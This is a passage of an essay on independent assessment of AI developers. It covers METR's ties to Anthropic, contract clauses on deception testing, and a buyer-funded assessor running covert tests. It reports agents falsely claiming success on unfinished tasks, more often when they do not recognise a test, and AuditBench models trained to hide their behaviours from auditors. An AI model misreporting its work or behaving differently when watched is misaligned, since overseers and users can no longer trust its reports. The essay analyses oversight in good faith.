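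An assessor can also be too close to a developer without taking its money. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR's unpaid work seems to meet this standard, but *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside. The essay also says METR is too small for the task and notes that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time.

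METR has repeatedly published criticism of Anthropic, which weakens the first objection, but the point about access is stronger. In October 2026, six METR employees began working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions. An assessor that wants to be invited back may soften its criticism, even if neither side mentions that future access could be refused.

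### A requirement on deceptive behaviour

Many buyers would like to know whether an AI agent lies about what it has done. A coalition's members could put this requirement in their contracts:

> The developer must test whether each model version it supplies misleads users about its own work. It must report the version, the method, the number of attempts, the results, who ran the test, and how the results affected the release.

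Here are two answers from an imaginary developer.

| Detail | Superficial answer | Usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | "All our latest models" | Version 4.2, which customers have used since March 3 |
| Method | "Rigorous adversarial testing" | The agent gets an office task that it can't finish and must then report to the user |
| Sample | "Extensive" | 2,000 attempts, covering 200 different tasks |
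| Result | "Met our internal standards" | The agent claimed success in 38 attempts (1.9%). In another 2,000, with signs of test recognition suppressed, it did so in 112 (5.6%) |
| Tester | "Our safety team and external partners" | A named laboratory wrote and ran the tests, and the developer paid it |
| Effect on release | "Informed our decision" | The developer released the agent with a default setting that makes a person confirm each report |

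A buyer can base a decision on the usable answer but not on the superficial one, even if everything in the superficial one is true. Suppose an accounting firm gives the agent 10,000 tasks a month and it fails to finish 500 of them. The firm should expect about 10 false reports of success a month at the 1.9% rate, or 28 at the 5.6% rate, which may be the better guide because real work isn't a test. The firm might then decide to keep the confirmation setting on, at least for work that goes to clients.

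A developer could supply every detail and still tell its customers little about how honest its models are. It could choose 200 tasks on which its models rarely lie, or train a model on similar tasks until the score improved without making the model more honest elsewhere. In AuditBench, training models not to confess their hidden behaviours greatly reduced confessions, but the behaviours remained. An auditor who had only asked those models about their flaws would have got a falsely reassuring result.

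The developer could also avoid scrutiny through timing or secrecy. It could deliver a perfect report on version 4.2 just before replacing it. Or it could show the full results only in a confidential online archive, to procurement staff who wouldn't recognize a worrying figure. Adding more fields to the requirement won't solve these problems, because the developer would still choose the test and most readers would still lack the skill to question it.

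### An assessor paid by the buyers

If 500 coalition members each spent 40 hours a year reviewing each of five developers, the reviews would take 100,000 hours a year, the work of more than 50 full-time employees. Few of the reviewers would know how to test a model. The members could instead pay one assessor to question the developers for all of them.

Judging by Anthropic's arrangement with METR, an assessor would need roughly six people for each of five developers, or 30 in total. If each person cost $400,000 a year, including overheads, and computing added $3 million, the total would be $15 million a year, or $30,000 per member. That is 2% of the $1.5 million that Anthropic's larger customers, excluding its top five, spend on average each year. Hiring these people might be harder than paying them, since the developers compete for the same specialists.

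An assessor working for buyers could write its own tests, keep them secret and change them often. It could run many of them through an ordinary customer account, on the version the buyers were using that week. The developer wouldn't know which requests were tests. The assessor could also plant flaws in open-weight models to measure how many its staff find. A developer unhappy with the results couldn't replace the assessor with a more lenient one.

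The assessor would still need the developer's cooperation to examine a model's internals, an unreleased version or incident records. Developers might share more with one assessor than with 500 companies, but members would have to write that access into their contracts, and each would decide for itself whether to buy from a developer that refused. The contracts should also allow the assessor to publish its findings. If a developer insists on redactions, the assessor should be free to tell members that it removed material and whether the removals affected its conclusion, as METR can.

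Buyers would still have a stake in the findings even if they paid the assessor. A company that has already built its products on a model would prefer to hear that the model is safe, and so would the manager who chose it. Members might also disagree about how strict the assessor should be. A hospital, for example, might want more caution than an advertising agency. The coalition could reduce the pressure on the assessor by fixing its budget for several years and letting it publish without members' approval.

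Publishing the results would bring back the free-rider problem, because companies that paid nothing could read them. Members could publish the findings about wider risks and keep private the details that matter mainly to them, such as how a model performs on their kind of work. The independent audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could supply some of the public findings, but until then members would be paying for information that also protects other people.
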